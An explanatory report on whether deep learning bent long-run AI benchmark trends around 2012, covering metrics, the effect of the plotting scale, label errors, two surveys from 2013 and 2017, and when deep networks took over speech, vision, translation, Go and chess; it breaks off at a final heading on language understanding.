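# Did deep learning bend long-run AI benchmark curves around 2012?

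## What would it mean for a benchmark curve to bend?

Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks of many layers, which researchers train on large amounts of data, usually using graphics processors. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, and training changes those numbers until the program's outputs match a set of examples. Between about 2009 and 2018, deep networks displaced older methods in speech recognition, image recognition, machine translation and the game of Go. The older programs relied more on human design. To recognise objects in photographs, the strongest teams of 2010 and 2011 computed hand-designed descriptions of small image patches, combined them into one long list of numbers per picture, and classified that list with a support vector machine, a standard statistical method. A deep network instead learns its own descriptions from the pixels.

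Most accounts date the change to 2012 because of one contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories. That year the only deep learning entry, AlexNet, got 16.4 percent of the images wrong, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own history, calls 2012 "a turning point". *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) quotes three pioneers, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, as saying that mainstream researchers had "largely forsaken" neural networks like AlexNet until then.

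Even so, the 2012 date is a convention. Discover reports that Sevilla and colleagues, who measured the computing power behind 123 milestone systems, put the start nearer to 2010. *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a popular account from Entropic Thoughts, says object detection accuracy started to climb in 2012 or 2013 after "years of nothing". This last claim is about the shape of a curve, so checking it requires first specifying what the curve plots and what other shapes it could have had.

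### Benchmarks and record series

A benchmark is a fixed test for comparing programs. It consists of a dataset that defines the task and a metric that scores each program's answers. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the practice in speech recognition and machine translation to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the ImageNet contest, the organisers published labelled training images, withheld the test labels, and scored every team on the same test. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how beating the best earlier score has since become the main way to justify a new method in machine learning.

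A record series keeps only the best result reported up to each date. The ImageNet winners' error rates form one, falling from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 25.8 in 2011, 16.4 in 2012 and eventually 2.25 in 2017, the last year in the table in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). A record series can stay flat but never get worse, since a weaker result sets no record. It also tends to be short, and its scores are comparable only if the test stays the same. ImageNet's test stayed only roughly the same. In 2011 the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories, dropping some, such as "New Zealand beach", that have no clear edges in a picture.

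Grace (2013) points out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that easily measured abilities may improve faster than the vaguer ones people care about, especially once researchers use the measure to guide their work. A steep series of benchmark records is therefore weak evidence about speech or vision as a whole, but better evidence about whether progress on one fixed test changed pace.

Four measures carry most of the history of speech, images, translation and Go.

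Word error rate is the number of words that a transcript wrongly inserts, deletes or substitutes, divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says twenty words and the transcript replaces two with other words, omits one and adds one, the rate is 4/20, or 20 percent.

ImageNet's measure is top-5 error. Each photograph has one label even if it shows both a strawberry and an apple, so the organisers let a program name five categories and count its answer as correct if any of them matches the label. A program whose five guesses all miss on 164 of 1,000 images has a top-5 error of 16.4 percent.

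BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a human reference, in runs of one to four words. It also penalizes outputs that are too short. Take the reference "the boat left port around noon" and the output "the boat left port about noon". Five of six single words match, three of five pairs, two of four triples and one of three runs of four. The geometric mean of those fractions is 0.54, usually written as 54 on a scale to 100. This good translation loses almost half the marks because of one synonym, so a change of a point or two in BLEU may not reflect a change in translation quality.

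Elo rates players against each other. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as one and a draw as one half. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76 and a lead of 400 gives 0.91. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares the underlying model to a lottery in which each player holds tickets in proportion to their strength, and whoever holds the ticket drawn wins the game. Elo is a logarithm of the number of tickets, so 400 extra points mean ten times as many.

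### Four ways for a record to go on

Suppose the record error on some benchmark starts at 40 percent and the old methods remove a tenth of the remaining errors each year (the prior rate). Deep learning arrives in year 6 (the break date). The table shows the record to year 8 and then extends each pattern to year 12.

| Year | Continuation | Level shift | Slope change | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
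| 1 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 2 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 | 36.0 |
| 3 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 32.4 | 32.4 |
| 4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 | 32.4 |
| 5 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 26.2 | 32.4 |
| 6 | 23.6 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 29.2 |
| 7 | 21.3 | 16.5 | 12.9 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 19.1 | 14.9 | 9.0 | 23.6 |
| 12 | 12.6 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 15.5 |

Under continuation, the new method takes over and programs work completely differently, but errors still fall by a tenth a year. A forecaster who had never heard of deep learning would have predicted year 12 correctly by extending the earlier trend.

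A level shift is a one-time jump. Errors fall by 30 percent in year 6 and then go back to falling by 10 percent a year, which puts the field a little under two and a half years ahead of its old schedule, and the lead stays that size. With a slope change, errors fall by 30 percent every year from year 6 on. The lead grows from about two and a half years in year 6 to seven in year 8, and by year 12 the record error is less than a quarter of what it would be after a level shift.

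In the restart example, the old methods stall at 32.4 percent for two years before the new one resumes progress at the old pace. Someone who compares only the years just before and just after the break date will see zero progress followed by rapid progress and report a slope change. The full series shows that the field has only returned to its earlier speed, two years behind schedule. The conclusion can therefore depend on how far back the record goes.

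In the year 6 row, the level shift and the slope change both stand at 18.4 percent, so nobody looking at the record that year could tell them apart. The size of the first leap, which makes a contest result famous, doesn't help distinguish them. Only results from later years can, and even then statistical tests may be needed if the data are noisy. Real series can also combine the two patterns. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted separate straight lines to language models with and without "reasoning", which means working through a problem at length before answering. On three of four capability metrics, the reasoning models showed both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

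### The verdict depends on the scale

So far, a steady pace has meant cutting errors by the same proportion each year, but that is only one possible definition. For example, a record error that falls from 40 to 20, 10 and 5 percent in successive periods can be plotted in three ways.

| Period | Raw error (%) | Log error (base 2) | Reciprocal error (items per mistake) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 5.3 | 2.5 |
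| 2 | 20 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 3.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 2.3 | 20 |
| Successive gains | 20, 10, 5 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.5, 5, 10 |

The same four numbers show progress slowing on the first scale, holding steady on the second and accelerating on the third. The choice of scale has changed actual conclusions. The blog post *more on progress in image recognition* (2017) withdraws its author's earlier statement that image recognition was "slowing down", because the ImageNet record looked like a straight line when plotted as log error. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the 2012 jump at three years of earlier progress on raw error, four on log error and six on the reciprocal.

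Grace states that progress that slows by one measure is always accelerating by some other. For any record that keeps improving, someone can even construct a scale that turns it into a straight line, jumps included. Two things limit this freedom. Equal scores stay equal on every scale, so the choice of scale can't remove a true plateau. It therefore doesn't affect the stall in a claimed restart, though it does affect the pace afterwards. An analyst can also choose the scale for a reason, before looking at the curve.

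Percentages give such a reason, because an error rate cannot fall below zero, so raw gains must shrink as a field nears perfection, however well the work is going. AI Impacts notes that going from 50 percent wrong to 49 should be easier than halving an error rate of 2 percent, although each removes one percentage point. Scores can also hide progress at the low end. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a benchmark registers progress only over a limited range of ability, since weak programs all fail it and strong ones all pass. A common remedy for both ends is the logit, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, which is among the transformations that *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) applies to percentage scores. The logit behaves almost exactly like log error at low error rates, but the two differ at high ones. On the 40-20-10-5 series, the logit's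 successive gains are 0.98, 0.81 and 0.75, a mild slowdown where log error shows none.

Fogelson and colleagues offer another argument for using log error. They start from the finding that a language model's prediction error falls roughly as a power of the computing power used to train it. The logarithm of the error rate therefore falls linearly with the logarithm of computing power, and also linearly with time if computing power grows exponentially. Halving the errors takes roughly 90 times as much computing power. This derivation concerns large language models, and applying it to the hand-designed systems of 2010 is an assumption.

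The reciprocal of the error rate is useful for judging how well a program can produce long stretches of transcript without a mistake. If an error at any step ruins a task, the longest task the program has an even chance of finishing is roughly proportional to one over the error rate per step. That length is between one and two steps at 40 percent error and about thirteen at 5 percent. For comparing eras of research, log error is the more sensible default, and raw percentages have the weakest case of the three.

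Elo ratings need no such transformation because they are already on a logarithmic scale. BLEU scores suit this method poorly. Two skilled human translators would not score 100 against each other, so the gap between a BLEU score and 100 is not an error rate, and its logarithm has no clear meaning.

*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more radically that slopes, jumps and extrapolated lines are meaningless unless the scores have natural units, and that most scores have none because they are just the fraction solved of a mixed set of tasks. It objects less to Elo. Word error rate and top-5 error fall in between. They count something definite, mistakes per word or per image, but halving the mistakes doesn't necessarily mean doubling the skill.

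### What wrong labels do to the curve

Transformed scales, such as log error and reciprocal error, magnify the low end of the error range, where faults in the test matter most. Suppose 2 percent of the test items are mislabeled, so that a perfect program would still show an error of 2 percent. If a program's true error halves from 8 percent to 4, 2 and then 1, its measured error falls from 10 percent to 6, 4 and then 3. Those are cuts of 40, 33 and 25 percent, so steady progress looks like a slowdown on the log scale. On the reciprocal scale, the true error would show progress accelerating, but the measured error shows almost no acceleration.

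Label errors are common. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag suspicious labels in ten well-known test sets. They then had five paid workers check each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest sets. They estimate that an average of at least 3.3 percent of labels are wrong across the ten sets. For ImageNet, they confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 validation images, close to 6 percent.

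The winning entries got top-5 error well below that 6 percent. With five guesses, a program can include both a dubious label and the right one, and in 597 of the 2,916 cases the workers saw both the official object and another in the picture. Northcutt and colleagues also found that larger networks reproduce systematic labelling mistakes more closely than small ones, which earns them credit for wrong answers. The lowest error rate that label mistakes allow therefore depends on the metric and the program. Newer tests have label errors too. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned up examples from fifteen popular benchmarks and found that leading language models still failed simple arithmetic word problems, failures that label errors can hide. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong answers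 from older benchmarks into later ones built on them. A flattening near the bottom of an error curve is therefore poor evidence that a method has stopped improving.

### What a forecaster needs to know

If new methods leave benchmark trends intact, forecasters can extend those trends without considering methods, but if new methods bend them, every long forecast includes an unstated guess about the next method. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) takes the second view of current systems, with a model in which exponential progress ends once breakthroughs stop.

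A wrong guess about whether a curve will bend can lead to a large forecasting error. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, Epoch AI finds that the record rose 6 points a year for models without reasoning and 14 a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The first reasoning model to set a record scored 136.6. At the old pace, the record would have been about 147 by June 2026, but it was 162.5.

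Policy may come to depend on the same judgement. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) discusses a threshold that a model would cross by causing AI progress to run at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. Applying this threshold requires defining the trend. The paper recommends measuring it over a fixed period, because a baseline that moves with the data would absorb a gradual acceleration, which might then never register as crossing the threshold.

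## What did surveys across fields find in 2013 and 2017?

Two surveys collected performance records from many fields and give a rough picture of progress before and after deep learning took hold, though they were not planned as a pair and share only some tasks. Grace published the first in August 2013, ten months after AlexNet's win, so nearly all of its data come from older methods. Sarah Constantin's *performance trends in ai* (2017) followed when deep learning had been winning contests for about five years.

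### Six areas of computing just before the change

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley released the first survey (MIRI 2013) because it wanted evidence about an "intelligence explosion", a hypothetical process in which AI systems improve the algorithms they run on and so become better at improving them. This motive had little to do with neural networks. Grace reasoned that the rate at which algorithms improved in the past offers a first guess at the speed of such a process. If algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, an intelligence explosion might take about that long. Whether progress is smooth also matters, because whoever makes a large jump can get far ahead of everyone else.

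Grace describes the result as "a collection of first glances". The data come from programming competitions, chess and Go rating lists, factoring records, software vendors' tests and government evaluations of speech recognition and translation. They mostly record outputs, such as speed and accuracy, because hardly anyone tracks researchers' hours. Grace estimates software's contribution by taking the total improvement and subtracting what faster computers would have achieved alone.

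Such a collection has a selection problem, because people tend to write about the algorithms that improved most. Grace therefore trusts competitions more than retrospective accounts, and tasks that someone singled out early more than tasks chosen after they had improved. Selection can greatly exaggerate progress, as in Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where a program has to determine whether some assignment of true and false to a logical formula's variables makes the formula true. The researcher João Marques-Silva selected formulas to illustrate how fast the field had moved, and the time needed to solve one of them fell from half an hour in 1994 to a hundredth of a second in 2001. At the average pace of the SAT competitions that Grace analysed, solving it would have become only about four times faster in those seven years.

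The table gives the main findings. Integer programming means finding the best plan when some quantities, such as the number of trucks, must be whole numbers. A stone is a unit of strength in Go, roughly one free move at the start for the weaker player.

| Area | Pace according to Grace | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% less time per year | Competitions, 2007–2011 |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | Rating lists |
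| Go | About one stone a year for three decades | Server ratings, matches and expert estimates |
| Factoring | Record grows by 5.5 digits a year | Record factorisations, with far more computing power over time |
| Integer programming | Some solvers double in speed every year | Tests chosen after the fact |
| Physics simulation | About half of the gains come from hardware | A report promoting such simulations |
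| Machine learning | "Steeply diminishing" gains in accuracy, some vision tasks recently faster | Government evaluations, contests and emails |

Across these areas, Grace estimates that better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware, or between a third and a half of the total improvement. Progress tended to be incremental, forming a "relatively smooth curve on the scale of years", which would help anyone who forecasts by extrapolating past trends.

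Progress looks less steady in the detailed figures than in the summary. In the main set of SAT problems, solving times fell by 13 percent a year between the 2007 and 2009 competitions and by 36 percent a year between 2009 and 2011. Even the average over both periods, 19 percent, was above the summary's range of 5–15 percent. The organisers switched to newer computers in 2011, but Grace doubts that this explains the difference.

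Chess had a jump too, in 2008, when the program Deep Rybka 3 took the lead. That year accounted for nearly all of chess's progress after 2006. One rating list moved to faster computers at about the same time, which makes its figures hard to interpret, but ratings also jumped on two other lists that kept the same hardware. Neither chess programs nor SAT solvers were using deep learning, so older methods could also produce sudden gains. This makes a single good year after 2012 weaker evidence that deep learning changed the trend.

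### Slow progress in machine learning

Grace found diminishing returns in machine learning as measured by percentage accuracy, so part of the slowdown could come from the scale. Grace recognises this, noting that one more point of translation accuracy is arguably worth much more at 90 percent than at 30.

In at least one case, progress slowed even when measured by the percentage fall in errors rather than the gain in accuracy. Parsing programs, which work out the grammatical structure of sentences, went from 60–77 percent accuracy in 1989 to 90 percent in 1992 and 93.2 percent in 2008. Even if accuracy started at 77 percent, errors fell by about 24 percent a year for the first three years, but by only about 2.4 percent a year for the next sixteen. These figures are rough because at least the later results are not directly comparable with one another.

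The evidence for faster progress in vision was mostly anecdotal. A team led by Quoc Le reported 15.8 percent accuracy at sorting images into 20,000 categories, which it described as a 70 percent relative improvement on earlier work. Grace also quotes a 2013 email from Yann LeCun about the reaction to AlexNet's win: "The entire CV [computer vision] community was stunned." LeCun saw little new in the method, which he called "my good old convolutional net", and credited the win to a very efficient program for graphics processors, a large dataset and eight months of trying out tricks.

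So Grace could report a sudden gain but had no later results to show whether faster progress followed. AI Impacts, which hosts a summary of the findings, warns that nobody has updated them since 2013 and that machine learning had generally made more progress by 2017.

### Why Davis expected plateaus

To explain the slow progress more broadly, Grace cited Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *The Singularity and the State of the Art in Artificial Intelligence* (2013), Davis argues that accuracy on most vision and language tasks rises to a plateau well below human ability and then barely improves. At that stage, he writes, going from 60 to 62 percent takes months of work, a vast amount of new data and half a dozen new techniques. He calls a relative gain of 5 percent "remarkable" and a gain of 10 percent "spectacular".

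Davis later wrote that the essay dates from May 2012, five months before AlexNet's win. AlexNet's accuracy was 13 percent higher than the runner-up's in relative terms.

In an email that Grace reproduces, Davis describes how a field reaches a plateau. Researchers begin with an almost trivial rule that does surprisingly well, such as assuming that a pronoun refers to the most recent possible noun, which is right about 75 or 80 percent of the time. A moderate amount of work then brings a noticeable improvement, and a huge amount of work, with masses of data and the best machine learning techniques, brings somewhat more. After that, researchers can only do more of the same, with smaller and smaller gains. Davis recalls a machine translation team getting a BLEU score of 37 when its competitors had 35, which seemed unimpressive until a specialist colleague explained that two points are really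 hard to gain.

Davis's other example is information extraction, in which programs pull facts out of news stories. A graduate student's program from 1979 got about 40 percent of the facts right, and 35 years later the best systems got about 65 percent. Davis stresses that these scores come from different tests and aren't comparable.

The essay traces the plateau to a lack of "real-world reasoning". In the sentence "I poured milk from the bottle to the cup until it was full," "it" means the cup, but if the last word were "empty", "it" would mean the bottle. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a program has to know what happens when someone pours. Davis thinks that simple rules can settle many ambiguities in language, but that a substantial fraction require this kind of understanding. A program without that understanding would stop improving once it had dealt with the easier cases.

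AlexNet's success doesn't refute this explanation. Davis writes that real-world knowledge is only occasionally useful for recognising a single object in the centre of a picture, but is much more important for complex scenes and video. ImageNet has one label per photograph, so it is closer to the single-object case. However, AlexNet is evidence against the broader expectation that vision software would improve only slowly.

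Davis also allowed that a conceptual breakthrough could transform the field, but saw no way to estimate how likely that was. The forecast of slow progress therefore applied only as long as researchers kept using the same methods, and past accuracy figures could not show how long that would be.

### Six verdicts from 2017

Constantin asked the question that had come too early for Grace, namely whether deep learning beat the earlier trend. The answer varied by field.

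| Field | Evidence | Constantin's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | ImageNet and handwritten digits | Jump in 2012 |
| Speech recognition | Telephone conversations and dictation | Jump in 2011 |
| Translation | BLEU scores from several contests and companies | Unclear |
| Other language tasks | Analogies, question answering, paraphrases | No better than trend |
| Strategy games | Chess and Go ratings | No clear jump |
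| Arcade games | Scores on Atari games | No earlier record for comparison |

Even for speech and images, Constantin was unsure whether the jumps were larger than the extra computing power would explain.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, assembled a much larger collection in the same year. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) merged data from both surveys with results from specialist websites and research papers. EFF wanted to know which kinds of AI it should start dealing with on "legal, political, and technical safety fronts". Readers can also check some of the verdicts against the collection's tables.

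In translation, Constantin doubted that neural networks improved BLEU scores at all, but the figures behind this doubt came from different tests. The best Arabic-to-English score at the OpenMT contest fell from 48 in 2008 to about 40 in 2012, more likely because the test material was harder than because the programs were worse. Eckersley and Nasser instead list results on fixed sets of news articles. On the English-to-German set, an older, phrase-based system scored 20.7 in 2014 and Google's neural system scored 26.3 in 2016. On the English-to-French set, the corresponding scores were 37 and 39.9. Neural networks did raise BLEU scores, but these series begin only in 2014, so they don't show how quickly the older systems had been improving.

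The EFF tables also fill part of the gap in arcade games. In Alien, for instance, the best program using a simple linear method scored 939 points in 2012, and a deep network scored 3,069 in 2015. But the earlier results in the tables for such games all date from July 2012, so they provide a starting level but no earlier rate of progress to extrapolate.

The conclusion about other language tasks is weaker than it looks. Constantin could only judge tasks with a long enough history to graph. In one of them, analogy questions from the US college entrance exam, none of the record results came from deep learning. Such a series can show that older methods kept improving, but not whether deep learning would have done better. Matrix factorisation, an older statistical technique, held the record for recognising paraphrases. Question answering provides the best evidence of the three, because neural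 networks were applied to it in 2014 and were not a sudden advance on the best programs of 2013.

Much the same applies to chess, where the leading programs did not yet use deep learning. The one deep learning program that Constantin discusses, Giraffe, was rated 2,412 in 2015, about the level of the best programs in the late 1990s. The largest jump in the chess record came in 2008, when the top rating on the list that Eckersley and Nasser reproduce rose from 2,935 to 3,238, or about six years of progress at the usual 50 points a year. Constantin attributes this jump to new hardware. Grace, in a more detailed analysis, attributes only part of it to hardware, since the average program on the list gained only 120 points when the computers changed. In Go, Constantin accepts that DeepMind's AlphaGo was notably stronger than earlier programs, but points out that it also used far more hardware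 and data.

### How the correction changed the picture

The ImageNet winners' results in the EFF tables show why Constantin withdrew the claim that image recognition was slowing down. The winners' accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points in 2013, 4.3 in 2014 and 3.8 in 2015, an apparent slowdown. But the winners cut the remaining errors by 28, 37 and 52 percent in those years, so progress measured by log error was speeding up. In 2016 they cut errors by only 16 percent.

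Constantin now saw roughly linear improvement on the log scale over 2010 to 2016 as a whole, with a break in 2012. That description matches a level shift, but it is hard to verify. The ImageNet record contains only one yearly change from before deep learning, a 9 percent cut in errors in 2011, which is not enough to establish a prior rate.

The same reasoning affects the verdict on speech, which Constantin did not revise. The post describes speech accuracy as improving linearly, which would mean that progress was accelerating when measured by log error.

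Switching to log error makes no such difference for handwritten digits. According to Constantin, the best error rate halved in about five years, from 0.7–0.8 percent in 1998 to 0.4 percent, and then took another 20 years to halve again. In the EFF tables, the second halving took only ten years, from 0.40 percent in 2003 to 0.21 percent in 2013, still slower than the first. The digit results also can't provide a before-and-after comparison, because LeCun's convolutional networks, the same family as AlexNet, were already among the best programs in 1998.

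### What the other collections could not show

Despite their size, the EFF tables were still missing early results. Those for Switchboard, a standard test of telephone speech recognition, begin in August 2011, and the first entry is already a deep network. The longest series, for chess, goes back to 1984, but deep learning had not yet taken over that field. EFF's project was active only during 2017, so it did not follow the fields much further either.

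Another collection, Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017), included technical results, figures on conference attendance and investment, and comparisons of AI systems with people. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field*, image and speech recognition were approaching human performance, if they had not already passed it. Such comparisons don't establish whether progress changed pace, since a field can reach human level by continuing an old trend or still fall short after a large jump.

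Epoch AI's 2026 study of acceleration compares rates of progress for language models with and without reasoning, a change that came much later than the one around 2012.

### Senses and symbols

Constantin noticed that the two clear jumps were in fields where programs work on images or sound, while language and strategy games, which use symbols, had no clear jump. Constantin speculated that deep learning might be best suited to sensory data because convolutional networks imitate the structure of the brain's sensory cortex. If so, arcade games might correspond to the motor cortex, which controls movement, and deep learning should do well in robotics too. Constantin also speculated that working with concepts and principles might be beyond the existing methods, a worry similar to Davis's argument about real-world reasoning.

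The evidence was thin even at the time. The pattern depends on six fields, and in several of them deep learning had barely competed or the records were too poor to judge. Timing could also explain the pattern, since deep networks took the lead in speech and images first, while researchers were still working out how to use them for language.

Later events favour the second explanation. The AI Index (2018) already singled out "considerable improvement in natural language" as one of the year's main developments. In 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a deep network that continues text. Its samples read smoothly at a glance but often made no logical sense, and one described unicorns with four horns. One could still argue then that deep learning could imitate the surface of language without handling the concepts. The reasoning models that have set records since 2024 make even this weaker version of the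 conjecture hard to defend, because they are deep networks that work through problems largely in words and symbols. The conjecture correctly described which fields changed first, but it was wrong about what deep learning could do.

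## When did deep learning take over in each field?

There are two reasonable ways to date a takeover. The first-record date is the year a deep network first beat the best earlier result on a benchmark. The majority date is the year most of the leading entries used deep networks. The two dates are about one to three years apart.

| Field | First record | Majority | Events behind the dates |
|---|---|---|---|
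| Phone recognition | 2009 | By 2012 | Toronto's network on the TIMIT test; five of the six best results |
| Telephone speech | 2011 | About 2012 | Switchboard result; adoption by four major research groups |
| Image classification | 2011 (traffic signs), 2012 (ImageNet) | 2013 | Contest wins; nearly all ImageNet entries |
| Translation | 2014 | 2016–2017 | English-to-French record; spread through the annual contest |
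| Go | 2015 | 2016 | AlphaGo; new versions of rival programs |
| Chess | 2017 | 2020 | AlphaZero; Stockfish adopts a network |
| Language understanding | 2018 (pretrained networks only) | 2019 | GPT and BERT on the GLUE test |

### How firm are the dates?

Deep learning took the lead only narrowly in phone recognition, the task of transcribing individual speech sounds rather than words. The standard test, TIMIT, consists of recorded English sentences. *Phoneme recognition in TIMIT with BLSTM-CTC* (2008) reports an error rate of 24.6 percent for a recurrent network, which reads its input step by step and remembers earlier steps. The best result at the time was 24.4 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant. A deep network from the University of Toronto took the lead in 2009, but Deng, Hinton and Kingsbury recall in *New Types of Deep Neural Network Learning for Speech Recognition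 and Related Applications* that it was only slightly better than the best single system before it. Hinton, Deng and colleagues add in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (2012) that another group achieved a similar improvement with older methods at about the same time.

The result on Switchboard, the telephone speech test, was much clearer. A network with seven hidden layers, trained on 309 hours of speech, matched a combination of older systems trained on 2,000 hours, and beat it on a second set of calls. Hinton and colleagues' paper was a joint statement by groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM, all of which had recently succeeded with deep networks. That supports a date of about 2012 for when most entries used deep learning, although it is not a count of entries.

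Russakovsky and colleagues report that the "vast majority" of entries in the 2013 ImageNet contest used deep convolutional networks. Of the 18 classification results they list for that year, nine beat AlexNet's. *Efficient Processing of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) reports that 4 entrants used graphics processors in 2012, and 110, almost all of them, did in 2014. Entropic Thoughts remarks that new techniques rarely take over a field within a year. Even in this contest, object detection, where programs must also locate the objects, lagged behind. The 2013 winner in that task still relied on hand-designed colour descriptions and used a convolutional network only to rescore its results.

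A neural system first set the record for English-to-French translation in autumn 2014, with a score of 37.5 BLEU. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) credits a different recurrent network with beating the best result that year by reranking the candidate translations of a statistical system, but the network's developers later put its score at 36.5, just below the previous record of 37. The field was still divided two years later. The programme of WMT (2016), the annual machine translation conference and contest, lists neural systems from several groups alongside papers on statistical and phrase-based translation. Google began moving its translation service to neural networks late that year.

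In Go, a deep network that did no search could already compete with a strong search program in 2014. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined deep networks with search, beat the European champion Fan Hui and the best existing programs in 2015. The older programs that Constantin lists for comparison, such as Crazy Stone and Pachi, used neither deep learning nor graphics processors. Crazy Stone and its rival Zen added deep networks in 2016.

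Chess followed in December 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72 in a match against Stockfish, the leading conventional program. Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020. That network has only a few layers, so a strict definition of deep learning might exclude it.

### Wins before AlexNet

Deep networks were winning contests three years before AlexNet. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* lists three handwriting competitions, in French, Arabic and Farsi, that recurrent networks won in 2009. Its author led the research group behind many of the early wins and so had an interest in stressing them, but the contest results support the account.

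Graves's *Offline Arabic Handwriting Recognition* describes one of these contests. Programs had to match images of handwritten Tunisian town names to the right postcode in a list of 937 towns. The best recurrent network got 93.4 percent right on the main test, and the best program from any other team got 89.4 percent. The network made 37 percent fewer errors than that program, which was also AlexNet's margin over the runner-up in 2012.

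Deep learning then took over traffic-sign recognition in 2011. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues organised a contest with 51,840 images of German road signs in 43 classes, which they describe in *Man vs. Computer* (2012). More than 20 teams entered the online round, using methods that included neural networks, support vector machines and random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The organisers also had 32 people classify the test images. In the results that the Institut für Neuroinformatik published, a committee of convolutional networks got 99.46 percent right, compared with 98.84 percent for people. A second convolutional network scored 98.31 percent and the random forests 96.14 percent. The random forests made about seven times as many errors as the winner.

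Deep learning started to win before 2012, as these results show, so for image recognition 2012 is best understood as the year when most researchers became convinced. AlexNet's proportional lead was the same as the Arabic handwriting network's, so its size can't explain why 2012 became the standard date. The difference was in how researchers reacted. Nearly everyone had switched to deep learning within a year of AlexNet, whereas AlexNet itself was still the only deep learning entry at ImageNet a year after the traffic sign contest.

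They had some reason to wait. Designers make road signs easy to tell apart, and both early contests used small images and a narrow set of categories. Success there did not prove that the same method could sort ordinary photographs into 1,000 categories.

### Why did some fields switch later?

Speech recognition could switch early because a neural network could replace one part of an existing system. In the older design, a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of sequences, modeled how sounds follow one another. A separate component scored how well each short stretch of audio matched each possible sound. Deep networks replaced only the scoring component, so the rest of the system could stay largely unchanged. They took a fixed window of audio as input, for example 11 consecutive slices.

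Researchers had tried using neural networks with a single hidden layer for speech recognition in the 1990s. Hinton and colleagues explain that the gains were too small to displace the established method, and that the computers and training algorithms of the time were inadequate for training networks with many layers on large datasets. Graphics processors later made training 10 to 100 times faster. Even so, according to Deng and colleagues, training was still too slow for anyone to run enough experiments to find out which parts of the successful approach mattered. An initial stage of training without labels seemed essential, but later turned out to be unnecessary when labelled speech was plentiful.

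**Image size and labelled data.** The traffic sign winners resized every picture to 48 by 48 pixels because their program needed training images of equal size. *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2012) reports 26,640 images in their training set. ImageNet had about 1.2 million, and its photographs required a resolution of about 256 by 256 pixels, so one pass through its training set meant processing roughly 1,300 times as many pixels.

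This workload was hard to manage without graphics processors. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported that they trained large networks more than 50 times faster than standard processors. AlexNet trained for five to six days on two graphics processors. At a fiftieth of that speed, training would have taken about nine months, and AlexNet's developers needed many runs to find good settings. The training method was already decades old. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* describes a similar case from 2010, when a plain network with no new algorithm set a record in handwritten digit recognition, largely because a graphics processor made it practical to train.

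**Sequences and attention.** Handwriting recognition is an easier sequence task than translation in two respects. The letters are output in the order they appear on the page, and the image provides at least as many steps as there are letters. Graves notes that the handwriting method depends on the second condition. Translation violates both conditions, because words change places and the translated sentence can be longer than the original.

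The first neural translation systems compressed the whole source sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers and generated the translation from that list. They tended to lose details of long sentences. A technique called attention, introduced in 2014, lets the network use the relevant source words each time it produces a new word.

Besides attention, the systems described in *Edinburgh Neural Machine Translation Systems for WMT 16* (Sennrich, 2016) split rare words into pieces, so that a fixed vocabulary could cover any word. To get more training data, the Edinburgh team machine-translated news text from the target language back into the source language and trained on the resulting pairs. With these and other methods, the team's scores rose by 4.3 to 11.2 BLEU points over its own baseline systems. Researchers spent much of the time between the first record and the majority date in translation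 on improvements of this kind.

A chess program examines millions of positions and has to judge each one. A neural network may judge a position better than a hand-written formula, but it takes much longer, so the program can examine fewer positions in the same time. AlphaZero searched about 80,000 positions a second, compared with about 70 million for Stockfish, so its network had to judge positions well enough to make up for the difference.

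Chess programmers already had fast formulas that evaluated positions well. Go programmers had nothing comparable, and their programs evaluated positions largely by playing out many simulated games, so a neural network was worth the extra computation sooner in Go. The network that the chess program Stockfish adopted in 2020 largely avoids the slowdown because it is small enough to run on an ordinary processor and, after each move, updates its first and largest layer instead of recalculating it from scratch.

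### What changed in language understanding in 2018?

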